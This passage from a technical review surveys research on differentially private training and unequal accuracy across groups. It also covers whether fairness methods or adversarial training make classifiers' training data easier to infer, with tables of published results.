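Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, retested the claim with more kinds of data. They used the Adult, LSAC, COMPAS and census employment datasets, and added celebrity photographs and a version of MNIST with few 8s. They compared two groups in each dataset. To tune the models, they tried all 384 combinations of settings on the smaller datasets and a random 150 on the others. The tuned and untuned private models had the same privacy budget, ε = 5, which did not count the privacy lost in the search. The table shows the statistically significant effects on two kinds of gap. "Removed" means that the tuned private model did no worse than the tuned non-private one.

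| Dataset | Groups | Did privacy widen the accuracy gap? | Effect of tuning | Did privacy widen the AUC gap? | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men, women | Yes | Narrowed | No | None |
| LSAC | Men, women | No | Narrowed | No | None |
| COMPAS | Men, women | Yes | Removed | Yes | Removed |
| Census employment | With and without vision difficulty | No | None | Yes | None |
| Celebrity photographs | With and without glasses | Yes | None | Yes | Narrowed |
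| MNIST | 2s, 8s | Yes | None | Yes | None |

Tuning raised overall accuracy on every dataset. Privacy had widened the accuracy gap on four of them, and tuning removed the extra gap on only one. The results come from five runs per model, with no correction for the large number of comparisons, so a few could be due to chance. Some of the statistically significant effects are also small. On Adult, the accuracy gap was 11.3 points without privacy, 12.0 with privacy and reused settings, and 11.8 with privacy and tuned settings.

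The table also shows that the accuracy gap and the AUC gap don't always widen together. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people within a group, whereas accuracy also depends on the cut-off for a positive decision. If private training lowered every score in one group by the same amount, the group's AUC would not change, but more of its qualified members would fall below a fixed cut-off. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues chose their models by AUC and did not report accuracy gaps.

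The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions. Demelius and colleagues ran significance tests on the earlier results and found that private training with reused settings had significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets, Adult and census income. Tuning removed the effect on census income but not on Adult, so the original evidence that tuning can remove an AUC gap caused by privacy comes mainly from census income. Both papers found that tuning helped on COMPAS. Tuning failed most clearly on the two image datasets, and Santana de Oliveira and colleagues had tested only tabular data.

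Tuning under private training is still worthwhile. Demelius and colleagues found that settings with high accuracy in ordinary training gave erratic results with DP-SGD, sometimes with a large accuracy gap between groups. Among private models, higher overall accuracy usually went with a smaller gap, and the most accurate models had similar gaps, so choosing settings for fairness as well as accuracy would have added little. A developer can therefore get most of the available benefit by tuning only for accuracy, which doesn't require knowing anyone's group.

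### Starting from a pre-trained model

A developer can also pre-train a network on a large public dataset without differential privacy, then fine-tune it on the private data with DP-SGD. The network can already detect useful features, such as edges and textures, so it needs fewer noisy steps to learn the new task.

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, pre-trained a network on 14 million photographs from ImageNet-21K, which mostly show ordinary objects. They then fine-tuned it to detect medical findings in two collections of chest X-rays:

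| X-rays | AUC, no privacy | AUC, ε = 8 | AUC, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (224,000 images) | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.863 |
| MIMIC-CXR (377,000 images) | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.764 |

They then divided the MIMIC-CXR patients by age, sex and race, including combinations of the three, and compared each group's AUC with the overall AUC. The differences were about the same for private models at ε = 8 as for non-private ones. For small groups, the private and non-private results varied more, but the average change was close to zero whatever the group's size. The pattern was similar on CheXpert and at smaller values of ε.

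The study by Berrada and colleagues is the best evidence that private training can be accurate without reducing performance more for some groups than others, because it uses a realistic task with real demographic groups. But it doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, because they also used much larger batches than usual, tuned the amount of noise, averaged the parameters over training steps, and chose a network without batch normalisation, a common component that is incompatible with DP-SGD. They measured the gaps between groups by AUC, so accuracy gaps at a fixed cut-off could differ.

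X-ray results from Berrada and colleagues suggest that pre-training can help even when the public data doesn't resemble the private data, since X-rays look very little like photographs of dolphins and cars. Earlier successes, they note, had all used similar data, which led to the common objection that pre-training would not help with medical or financial records, where similar public data is often impossible to find. They also fine-tuned a network to recognise 365 kinds of places at ε = 8. It reached 58.2% accuracy after pre-training on 4 billion web images and 56.6% after pre-training on ImageNet-21K, so the much larger dataset helped only a little.

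Resemblance between the public and private data could still matter for particular groups. If the public data contains few examples resembling a group's data, the network's features may fit that group poorly, and private fine-tuning would have to compensate. The DP guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't protect people whose photographs are in the public dataset.

Pre-training does not always prevent unequal losses. In *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*, Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pre-trained models in four of their five experiments. With ordinary training, the gap between the best-served and worst-served group was wider at ε ≈ 1 than without privacy in all of them. In the most extreme case, a model classified celebrities as blond or not, and the groups were the four combinations of gender and hair colour. The accuracy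 gap was 56 points without privacy and 77 with it.

These results may differ from the X-ray results for several reasons. Only 1,387 of the 163,000 photographs showed blond men, and a model can classify most of the others correctly by treating gender as a clue to hair colour. Even the non-private model made many errors on blond men, so their gradients were probably already large. Hansen and colleagues also measured accuracy instead of AUC.

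### Changing how gradients are clipped

Other researchers have tried to correct DP-SGD itself. In the invented batch from the previous section, clipping at C = 1 cut the total contribution of the ten minority gradients, each of length 4, from 40 to 10. The 90 majority gradients, each of length 0.5, still contributed 45.

Xu and colleagues proposed DP-SGD-F, which gives each group its own clipping bound, with a higher bound for groups that lose more from clipping. In the invented batch, a bound of 4 for the minority would restore its contribution to 40. But the noise has to be large enough to hide any one person, including a member of the group with the highest bound, so it would have to be four times as large. The developer must also know each person's group during training, so the method can't help a minority that nobody has labelled.

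The loss of accuracy seems to vary. In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) could not get good overall accuracy from DP-SGD-F on several larger datasets. On Adult, DP-SGD-F was more accurate overall than their own correction, described below, but left a wider gap between groups.

Esipova and colleagues proposed DP-SGD-Global-Adapt, which doesn't need group labels. It multiplies all the gradients in a batch by the same number, chosen so that the longest ones fit under the bound. In the example, this number is ¼, so the combined gradient goes from (45, 40) to (11.25, 10). Its direction stays the same, so the minority keeps its 47% share of the total. But its length is now only 15, compared with 46 under ordinary clipping. The noise is the same size under both methods, so it is about three times as large relative to the shorter gradient.

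A few extremely long gradients could therefore shrink everyone's contribution to almost nothing. To prevent this, the method adjusts its threshold during training, based on a noisy count of how many gradients exceed it. With ten times as much noise on the count as on the gradients, the usual setting, the count uses only about as much of the privacy budget as reducing the gradient noise by 0.5% would.

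Esipova and colleagues reported that Global-Adapt gave better accuracy and smaller accuracy gaps than ordinary DP-SGD on four datasets, but they used one fixed group of settings. Demelius and colleagues tuned both methods and found that Global-Adapt gave a significantly smaller accuracy gap on only two of their six datasets. They concluded that it is not a robust solution, though it rarely made things worse. However, those two datasets, the celebrity photographs and MNIST, were the ones where privacy had widened the accuracy gap and tuning alone had not narrowed it. Global-Adapt also raised overall accuracy on both, so using it together with tuning may be more useful than one would expect from two datasets out of six.

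Adapting the clipping bound can also backfire. *Adaptive clipping* usually lowers the bound C when fewer than a chosen share of gradients exceed it. As the model learns the majority, most gradients become short, so C keeps falling. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* illustrates this by estimating the average of numbers, 60% of them near 0 and 40% near 1. The right answer is 0.4. Each number pulls the estimate towards itself, and its gradient is its distance from the estimate. Once C is tiny, every number pulls equally hard, regardless of distance. The 60% outweigh the 40%, and the estimate ends up at 0.

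The paper proposes a minimum value for the clipping bound C. On a version of MNIST with few 8s and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), this raised accuracy on the worst-served class by more than 10 percentage points over adaptive clipping with no minimum, and by 5 points over a constant bound. These results concern gaps between classes, and the minimum is another setting to tune. The paper lists Esipova and colleagues' method among those whose bound can shrink too far.

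### Giving the worst-served group more weight

A developer can instead leave clipping unchanged and put more minority examples in each batch. Kulynych and colleagues developed DP-IS-SGD, which uses importance sampling to draw each example with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its group. If the hypothetical batch had 50 examples from each group, the minority would contribute 50 after clipping and the majority 25.

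Oversampling a small group weakens the privacy guarantee because ε grows roughly in proportion to the probability of drawing an example. People who appear in more batches have more of their information exposed, and the guarantee must hold for everyone, so ε depends on the highest probability. With two groups, equal representation means drawing members of the smaller one five times as often as under uniform sampling if it makes up 10% of the data, and 50 times as often if it makes up 1%. Keeping ε constant then requires much more noise or fewer training steps.

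On the celebrity photographs, with ε between 2 and 12, DP-IS-SGD reduced the accuracy gap by 40 to 60 percentage points compared with ordinary DP-SGD, while overall accuracy fell by about 8 points. Results were similar on another set of faces. On iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, the gap also narrowed but overall accuracy fell sharply, probably because the smallest group was very small.

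Importance sampling works in private training even though it often fails in ordinary deep learning. Without privacy, a large network can memorise its few minority examples, so its training accuracy on them is high even when it does badly on new ones. Showing it the same examples more often then changes little. Private training limits memorisation, so accuracy on the training data is a better guide to accuracy on new data. If extra sampling helps the minority during training, the benefit is therefore more likely to carry over to new examples.

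Kulynych and colleagues proved a version of this. For any measure between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, the average difference between training data and new data is at most

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

With δ = 0, this bound is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.999 at ε = 8, so the proof guarantees almost nothing at the budgets most experiments use. But in the paper's own experiments on the celebrity photographs, the difference between training and test accuracy for the worst-served group shrank as privacy became stricter.

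Hansen and colleagues found a similar effect with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Instead of the average loss over all examples, group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

minimise over θ the maximum over groups g of [the average of ℓ(θ, x, y) in group g].

They trained models with and without group DRO, and with and without privacy. Besides hair colour, the tasks were classifying blog posts by topic, judging whether product reviews were positive (separately for the UK and the US), and predicting share price volatility from recordings of company earnings calls. The groups in these tasks differed by gender, or by gender and age. Each cell in the table shows the result without privacy, then the result at ε ≈ 1.

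| Task and measure | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, group DRO | Overall score, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour (accuracy) | 0.556 → 0.770 | 0.514 → 0.056 | 0.95 → 0.87 |
| Blog topics (F1) | 0.108 → 0.136 | 0.078 → 0.077 | 0.69 → 0.63 |
| UK reviews (F1) | 0.018 → 0.037 | 0.030 → 0.025 | 0.93 → 0.82 |
| US reviews (F1) | 0.055 → 0.109 | 0.036 → 0.021 | 0.90 → 0.34 |
| Volatility (squared error, lower is better) | 0.302 → 0.573 | 0.221 → 0.421 | 0.81 → 0.83 |

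F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Privacy widened every gap under ordinary training. Under group DRO, privacy narrowed four of the five gaps, but only the hair-colour result is convincing. The changes for blogs and both sets of reviews are smaller than the variation between runs, and the model for US reviews had become nearly useless.

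The hair-colour result shows why the effects of two methods can't simply be added. Privacy alone widened the gap by 21 points and group DRO alone narrowed it by 4, so adding these effects would predict a gap of 73 points for the combination, but the actual gap was 6. The gap was smaller partly because accuracy fell in the best-served groups, but accuracy for blond men was also much higher than under ordinary private training.

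Hansen and colleagues explain this by treating differential privacy as regularisation, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Earlier work had found that group DRO needs strong regularisation. Without it, a large network can fit every group's training examples almost perfectly. No group then has a high training loss for group DRO to reduce, even though the model still fails on new members of the small group. If the privacy noise prevents such a close fit, the worst-served group's training loss stays high and group DRO continues to target it.

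The mathematical result they cite for this reading is about noise in a network's inputs, but DP-SGD clips the gradients and adds noise to them. Kulynych and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They added noise to the gradients in group DRO and two other methods, without clipping or a privacy guarantee. The noise generally worked about as well as standard regularisation. With group DRO, however, it was slightly better on one language dataset (78% accuracy for the worst-served group, against 76%) and clearly worse on iNaturalist (56% against 67%).

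The text evidence in these experiments comes from DistilBERT, a small language model. Hansen and colleagues trained only its last layers, and only for classification. Their results may not carry over to large models that generate text, which have no single measure of accuracy to compare between groups.

### A limit on how far privacy can move fairness

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, proved that the effect of privacy on group fairness shrinks as the dataset grows, at least for simple models. They start from the model's confidence margin on an example, which is its score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin is positive if the model is right and negative if it is wrong.

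Suppose private training moves the model's parameters from θ to θ′, and this changes every margin by at most 0.1. Someone with a margin of 0.5 will still get the right answer. Someone with a margin of 0.05 might not. Privacy can therefore change a group's accuracy only through people with small margins, and if nobody in the group has a margin between −0.1 and 0.1, its accuracy can't change at all. This is why confident models get a tighter bound. In general, for a group g,

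|accuracy_g(θ) − accuracy_g(θ′)| ≤ (average of L/|margin| in group g) · ‖θ − θ′‖,

where L is the fastest that an example's margin can change as the parameters move. In a linear model, L is proportional to the size of the input values. Equalised odds, and demographic parity when there are two labels, can also be written in terms of accuracy on parts of the data, so similar bounds apply to them.

The next step is to limit how far privacy moves the parameters. For a model with p parameters and n training examples, Mangold and colleagues show that the distance is, with high probability, at most about

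constant × √p / (nε).

Doubling the amount of data therefore halves the bound, while quadrupling the number of model parameters doubles it. The calculations used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, at ε = 1. With 182,000 celebrity photographs, privacy could change the fairness measures by at most about 0.10. With 1.5 million US census records, the limit was 0.0026, about a quarter of a percentage point. With fewer than about 100,000 records, the bound was too loose to be useful, though the actual changes were much smaller than it allowed.

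The proof requires the loss to have a single lowest point and to curve upwards around it in every direction. Deep networks don't meet this condition, so the bound doesn't contradict the large gaps in the image experiments. The bound could apply to a linear classifier trained privately on features from a fixed, pre-trained network. It limits only the change that privacy causes, so a model that was already unfair can remain just as unfair when trained privately.

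A developer can calculate the bound from the private model alone, without training a non-private one. Group size doesn't appear in the bound directly, so even a small group has a tight bound if the model classifies its members confidently, while a large group has a loose one if many of its members are borderline cases.

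## Do fairness constraints expose training data?

A fairness constraint can push a model to fit a small group's training examples more closely. If the model memorizes those examples without learning much about the group in general, an attacker can more easily work out who was in the training data (membership inference). The group then gains accuracy but loses privacy, whereas private training often has the opposite effect. Evidence on how common this is remains mixed. In some experiments, fairness methods made membership inference easier for small groups, while in others they made it harder on average.

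### Fitting a few examples

Chang and Shokri (2020) ran the first systematic test in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained models with and without an equalised odds constraint, which they imposed using the method from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. The constraint requires the groups' error rates on the training data to differ by no more than a chosen amount, δ (unrelated to the δ in differential privacy). They then ran the simple loss attack on both kinds of model, with a separate threshold for each subgroup (each combination of group and true label), because a loss that is low for one subgroup may be normal for another.

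The artificial dataset had 2,500 records, half of them used for training. The minority group made up 20% of the data, and only a tenth of its members had a negative label, so the training set contained about 25 minority records with negative labels. The table shows results for a small neural network trained without the fairness constraint and then with it (δ = 0.001).

| Subgroup | Training records | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
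|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, negative | about 25 | 48% → 81% | 42% → 54% | 60.7% → 68.3% |
| Minority, positive | about 225 | 86% → 87% | 85% → 84% | 52.9% → 54.2% |
| Majority, negative | about 500 | 85% → 81% | 85% → 81% | 52.1% → 51.9% |
| Majority, positive | about 500 | 89% → 87% | 89% → 86% | 52.2% → 52.1% |

The constraint raised accuracy on the minority's negative examples by 33 points on the training data but by only 12 on new data. Chang and Shokri argue that the model had too few examples to learn a general pattern, so it equalised the error rates by memorising those examples. They measured memorisation by comparing the model's loss on a record with and without that record in its training data. This difference doubled for the subgroup, and the attack's success on one record rose from 63% to 93%.

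Much of the improvement in fairness also appeared only on the training data. In a similar run, the largest difference in error rates between groups fell from 37 percentage points to 0.1 on the training set, but only from 43 to 28 on the test set.

The attack scores for small subgroups are inflated because Chang and Shokri chose the thresholds that best separated members from non-members, which a real attacker couldn't do without knowing which records were members. With 25 members, 25 non-members and no leakage, the best threshold would still be right about 58% of the time on average, compared with 52% for 500 of each. The unconstrained model's scores are close to these baselines, so they are weak evidence that it leaked more about the smallest subgroup. The increase under the fairness constraint is stronger evidence, because attack accuracy on the smallest subgroup still rose from 53% to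 61% with a single threshold for the whole dataset, which largely avoids the inflation.

Chang and Shokri repeated the test with decision trees on three real datasets: bank marketing, COMPAS and law school records. The table shows which subgroup's risk rose most in each dataset.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Subgroup's share of records | Attack accuracy, unconstrained | Attack accuracy, fair |
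|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 0.7% | 64.5% | 70.7% |
| COMPAS, race | 15.6% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| COMPAS, gender | 40.0% | 57.6% | 59.9% |
| Law school, race | 2.7% | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| Law school, gender | 2.5% | 72.4% | 78.8% |

The three largest increases were all in subgroups with less than 3% of the records. One of these, in the law school data divided by race, appears from its size to be white students who failed the bar exam, a group that fairness constraints are not usually meant to help. The unconstrained model was worse at recognising them than at recognising other students who failed. The constraint raised accuracy on them from 43% to 54% on the training data but only from 11% to 12% on new data, so they gained almost nothing from it despite the extra exposure.

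Memorising data to equalise errors doesn't explain every case. When Chang and Shokri divided the same students by gender, the training error rates already differed by only about 3 points. For failing students of one gender, the model's accuracy hardly changed on training or test data, yet attack accuracy rose by 5 points. This is possibly because the fairness method returns a random mixture of several trees, which may reveal more than a single tree does. Comparing it with a mixture trained without the fairness constraint would test this.

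### Lower confidence in fair image classifiers

In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a different result with neural networks that classify faces. They made the training data 90% one gender and 10% the other, then compared an ordinary "biased" model with one trained using a fairness method. Their main method, fair mixup, trains the model on blends of examples from different groups.

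The experiments used two standard attacks, LiRA and one that trains an attack model on the classifier's confidence scores. They also included versions of both attacks, built for the study, that use the scores of the biased and fair models together. The LiRA figures are true-positive rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Dataset | Attack | Biased model | Fair model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
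| CelebA | Score-based accuracy | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| | LiRA true-positive rate | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| UTKFace | Score-based accuracy | 58.5% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| | LiRA true-positive rate | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| FairFace | Score-based accuracy | 63.6% | 63.3% | 65.2% |
| | LiRA true-positive rate | 1.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% |

The fair models were harder to attack on all three datasets, though only slightly on FairFace under the score-based attack. Tian and colleagues found that fairness methods lowered the model's confidence on most training examples, which made them look more like examples outside the training set. Blending examples also tends to reduce overfitting, regardless of its effect on fairness. But on CelebA the score-based attack was also less effective against models trained with resampling, reweighting, explicit constraints or a method that removes group information, so blending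 can't be the whole explanation.

These results are compatible with Chang and Shokri's. The fairness methods lowered confidence for the majority but raised it for the minority, and Tian and colleagues reported attack success for the whole dataset. Suppose attack accuracy fell from 60% to 53% for a majority with 90% of the records and rose from 60% to 70% for the minority. The average would fall to about 55%, even though the minority was more exposed. We can't tell whether this happened without attack results for each group.

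### How often would an attacker have both models?

A fairness method changes a model's scores for training examples differently from its scores for other examples, so comparing the models with and without the method helps identify training data. A photograph is more likely to be a training example if its score changes the way training examples' scores typically do.

On CelebA, the combined score-based attack was 7 points more accurate than an attack on the fair model alone, but less than 1 point more accurate than an attack on the biased model, so someone with both models could do almost as well by attacking only the biased one. Combining the models helped LiRA more, doubling the share of members it identified on CelebA, but only to 1.2%. Tian and colleagues did not compare two biased models trained on the same data, so some of the gain may come from having a second model of any kind.

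The paper describes three ways an attacker could get both sets of scores. The attacker could record a commercial model's answers over time and wait for the company to make the model fairer, report the bias to prompt a correction, or take part in a project that shares several versions of a model. These are plausible, but the paper gives no evidence of how often they occur.

The attack works only if the attacker queried the old model about the target person before the company replaced it, or still has access to it. It uses confidence scores, so it doesn't work in this form if the company publishes only decisions. The attacker also has to train substitute models that imitate both versions. If the company changed its training data at the same time, the difference in scores would reflect that as well. The attack therefore seems most realistic for a former customer or project partner with detailed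 records, and less so for an outsider who discovers the model after the correction.

A larger fairness correction gives the attacker more differences to compare between the biased and corrected models. When Tian and colleagues reduced the imbalance in the CelebA training data from 90–10 to 75–25, leaving less to correct, the combined score-based attack was 58.3% accurate, slightly below the 58.7% for the attack on the biased model alone.

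### What averages hid

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) looked at subgroups directly. It tested five fairness methods on six real datasets and an artificial one, with decision trees, random forests and neural networks. Three of the methods alter or reweight the training data, one is the constrained training that Chang and Shokri used, and one adjusts the predictions of a finished model.

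Averages hid losses of accuracy in some subgroups. Suleymanov and colleagues report that overall accuracy changed by no more than 1–3 points, but accuracy for single subgroups changed by up to 33. In one set of decision-tree results on the bank data, adding synthetic records cut accuracy from 58% to 35% for customers under 25 who had accepted the bank's offer and raised it from 82% to 90% for those who hadn't. The first subgroup is so small that its loss hardly affects overall accuracy.

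The method that adjusts predictions after training could reduce accuracy much more. It brought membership inference attacks close to random guessing, but on the synthetic data it also cut accuracy on the majority group's negative examples from 88% to 5%.

The evidence on privacy is less clear. The smallest subgroups tended to be the most exposed, so an average understated their risk, but this was also true without a fairness method. The fairness methods had no consistent effect on privacy risk. Constrained training gave the largest reductions for random forests but did poorly with decision trees and neural networks. Reweighting gave small reductions in the simpler models, and a method that alters the input features sometimes raised the risk and sometimes lowered it.

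Suleymanov and colleagues offer a reason why small groups should be more exposed. If the model learns about each group largely from that group's own records, removing one of the group's n records removes about 1/n of its information about the group. The model's score for the person whose record was removed then changes by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n. This argument assumes that the groups' data are fairly distinct, and it approximates the model's behaviour near its final parameters.

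Two of their three attacks also use the true answers to choose the best threshold for each subgroup, so they overstate the risk to small groups, as described above. Averaging over 20 runs doesn't correct this, because the error is in the same direction every time. Their version of LiRA showed a similar pattern, and the theory predicts it. Small groups are therefore probably more exposed, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

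### Why the results differ

Attack strength explains only part of the disagreement. Chang and Shokri found that the constraint raised the risk to the smallest subgroup by 7 or 8 points whether their attack used one threshold for everyone or a separate one for each subgroup. Tian and colleagues found that fair models resisted both LiRA and the simpler attack. Using a stronger attack on a single model didn't reverse either result. Giving the attacker a second model did, but that changes the attacker's access as well as the attack's strength.

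Group size matters more. When Chang and Shokri made the minority or its negative subgroup smaller, the fairness constraint raised that subgroup's privacy risk more. Adding data in the same proportions reduced the risk in both fair and unconstrained models, so the number of examples matters as well as the group's share. A 10% minority may provide enough examples for the model to learn a general pattern in a large dataset but not in a small one.

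Whether a fairness constraint makes attacks more accurate can depend on the fairness measure. Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates but doesn't constrain predictions on negative examples. On the artificial data, where the poorly served subgroup consisted of negative examples, this measure left attack accuracy unchanged at about 61%. Requiring equal false-positive rates instead raised it to 68%, as equalised odds had. A constraint raises the risk mainly when it forces the model to improve on examples that it can't learn from general patterns.

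A model can also satisfy equalised odds without fitting any group more closely. When Chang and Shokri achieved this by adjusting the finished model's decisions, attack accuracy on the smallest subgroup fell from 64% to 55%. The adjustment equalised error rates by cutting accuracy on the majority's negative examples from 86% to 48%.

The model must also be flexible enough to memorise its training data. In the law school data divided by race, the constraint raised attack accuracy on the worst-served subgroup from 56% to 58% with trees of depth 5, from 71% to 82% at depth 10, and from 87% to 96% at depth 15. The shallow trees couldn't fit the small subgroups well even on the training data.

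### Unequal risk under differential privacy

A differential privacy guarantee sets the same limit on everyone's risk, but actual risk can vary below it. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) therefore proposes judging a private model's fairness partly by each group's exposure. It estimates exposure from the gap between the group's training and test losses, which limits how well a simple loss-threshold attack can do. This method doesn't require training shadow models, but a stronger attack could exceed the estimate.

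Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measured exposure with an attack that sets a separate loss threshold for each record. They trained 400 models, each on a random half of the data, and averaged the attacker's advantage over guessing within each group. The advantage is twice the attack accuracy minus 1, so 55% accuracy gives an advantage of 10 percentage points. The table shows the difference in average advantage between the most and least exposed groups, in percentage points.

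| Data and groups | Model | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | Linear | 11.1 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| MNIST, digits | Convolutional network | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Adult, gender | Linear | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Law school, race | Linear | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| UTKFace, ethnicity | Convolutional network | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.24 |

DP-SGD narrowed every gap but did not eliminate any of them. The largest gaps were between digits, which are classes rather than demographic groups. Gaps between demographic groups were under 2 points even without differential privacy. Choosing a threshold from 400 known results also inflates the attacker's measured advantage, by about 6 points for a record that leaks nothing. The inflation affects every record, so most of the error cancels when one group's advantage is subtracted from another's.

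In this case the choice of attack changed the conclusion. For the convolutional network on MNIST, an attack with one threshold for everyone found a gap between groups of 2.45 points without privacy and 2.63 with DP-SGD, which suggests that DP-SGD made protection slightly less equal. With one threshold per group, the gap hardly changed. Only the attack with a separate threshold for each record showed the gap narrowing, from 4.9 points to 3.5.

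Yang and colleagues also found that groups with larger average gradients, relative to the gradient of the whole batch, were at greater privacy risk. Such a group has more influence on the model, so the model retains more information about its members. Clipping limits this influence, which protects these groups but also tends to make the model less accurate for them.

Two corrections to DP-SGD therefore conflict. Xu and colleagues' DP-SGD-F raises the clipping bound for groups that lose more from clipping, so that the model can learn them. Yang and colleagues' DP-SGD-S lowers the bound for groups that contribute more to the gradient, so that the model memorises them less. At ε = 10, DP-SGD-S reduced the risk gap on UTKFace from 1.19 to 0.74 points, but overall accuracy fell from 86.8% to 84.6%. Since hard-to-learn groups often have large gradients, a developer may have to choose between more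 equal accuracy and more equal privacy.

Differential privacy can also protect people by making the model useless for them. Suleymanov and colleagues trained differentially private random forests after applying fairness methods to the bank data. In one set of results, attack success fell to within 2 points of random guessing for every subgroup. But with all four fairness methods tested, accuracy for customers who had accepted the offer fell below 5%, both for those over age 25 and for those under it. The two age groups looked more equal partly because the model misclassified nearly all of these customers in both.

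### Inferring a sensitive attribute

Attribute inference is a different kind of attack, in which the attacker tries to learn a fact about someone, such as their race or sex, from the model's output. The target need not be in the training data. A model that reveals nothing about who was in its training data could therefore still reveal a new applicant's group if its decisions correlate with group membership.

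Fairness can help here, since demographic parity removes exactly that correlation. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, proved that for two groups, an attacker who sees only the model's yes-or-no decisions can achieve an accuracy of at most

½ · (1 + difference in acceptance rates),

where accuracy is the average of the attacker's success rates on the two groups. The invented lender from the first section accepted 35% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. An attacker who guesses "group 1" for everyone accepted and "group 2" for everyone rejected is right about 35% of group 1 and 80% of group 2, which averages 57.5%. The formula gives the same figure. If the acceptance rates were equal, the attacker could do no better than guess.

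The lender's decisions satisfied equalised odds perfectly, so equalised odds doesn't prevent the attack. Aalmoes and colleagues also found this in their experiments. Equalised odds would help against an attacker who already knew whether each person would repay, because the decision would then add no information about that person's group.

Aalmoes and colleagues' attack identified race with 56% accuracy and sex with 58% from a model's decisions alone on US census records, and with 61% and 68% from its scores. Enforcing demographic parity reduced the accuracy of the attack on decisions to about 50%. To protect the scores, they trained a second network to guess each person's group and penalised the model when the guesses were right, which also brought the attack's accuracy close to 50%. Enforcing parity reduced the model's accuracy by about 15% on the census data and 5% on a set of medical records.

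Equalizing a model's decisions across groups doesn't remove group information from inside the model. On CelebA, Tian and colleagues' fairness method reduced an attacker's accuracy at guessing gender from 56.5% to 47.5% when the attacker saw only the model's scores. An attacker who could read the network's internal features still had 82.9% accuracy, compared with 83.4% before. An attacker with the scores of both the biased and fair models reached 75.2%, well above the accuracy with either model's scores alone. The fairness method tends to move the two groups' scores in opposite directions, so the change in a person's score helps reveal their gender.

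*Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022) shows that knowing a model is fair can help an attacker reconstruct the sensitive attributes in its training data. The attacker guesses each person's group, then makes the smallest confidence-weighted changes that satisfy the known fairness constraint. Suppose a training set has 50 people from each group, the model accepts 40 people in total, and its developer has announced that the acceptance rates are equal. Each group must then have 20 accepted members. If the attacker's first guess puts 28 of the accepted people in group 1, at least 8 of those guesses are wrong, and the attacker should change the least certain ones.

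The protection may also depend on the make-up of the data. *Dikaios* (2022), which presents a tool for auditing this risk, found that the success of attribute inference against models trained with fairness methods varied widely and unpredictably as the groups' proportions changed. A developer who relies on fairness to hide a sensitive attribute would therefore need to test the attack on the model's own data, using the scores and model versions that outsiders can see.

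## Does adversarial training expose training data?

Adversarial training usually makes it easier for an attacker to work out which examples were in the training data. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and the size of the effect varies widely. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training nearly tripled the share of training images that an attacker could identify, while a modified version of the method added little or nothing. The likely cause is that the model learns to resist adversarial changes to its training examples but often fails to resist them on new examples, and an attacker can detect the difference. The risk from fairness constraints has a similar cause.

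### How robustness reveals training images

Adversarial training rewards the right answer on altered versions of each training image, so the model has to fit a neighbourhood around each image. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, compare this to adding "virtual training points" around each real one. Fitting these points should give each image more influence over the model. To test this, they removed ten CIFAR-10 images from the training set, one per class, retrained the model and measured how much its confidence on those images changed, repeating the experiment six times. The robust model's confidence changed more than an undefended model's.

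Robustness around the training images carries over poorly to new images. These are the accuracies of a CIFAR-10 model after PGD adversarial training with a radius of 8/255, which lets each pixel change by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255:

| | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.99% | 87.25% | 12.7 points |
| Robust accuracy | 96.1% | 46.6% | 49.5 points |

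An attacker can exploit the gap in robust accuracy by altering a picture with PGD and guessing that it was in the training set if the model still classifies it correctly. This rule correctly identifies 96.1% of members and 53.4% of non-members, so it is right 74.7% of the time when there are equal numbers of each. On unaltered pictures, the same rule is right only 56.4% of the time.

Song and colleagues ran slightly more refined attacks, which guessed "member" when the model's confidence in the correct label exceeded a threshold. Against the robust model, this was 75.7% accurate with altered pictures and 74.9% accurate with unaltered ones. Against an undefended model, it was 57.4% accurate with unaltered pictures. An attacker doesn't need to alter the pictures, because the robust model's confidence on unaltered ones already differs between training and test images. The gap in clean accuracy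 is a poor indicator of this difference.

### Six defences, three datasets

Song and colleagues tested six defences against adversarial examples. Three of them train on altered images:

- PGD adversarial training.
- Distributional adversarial training, which penalises large alterations instead of forbidding them.
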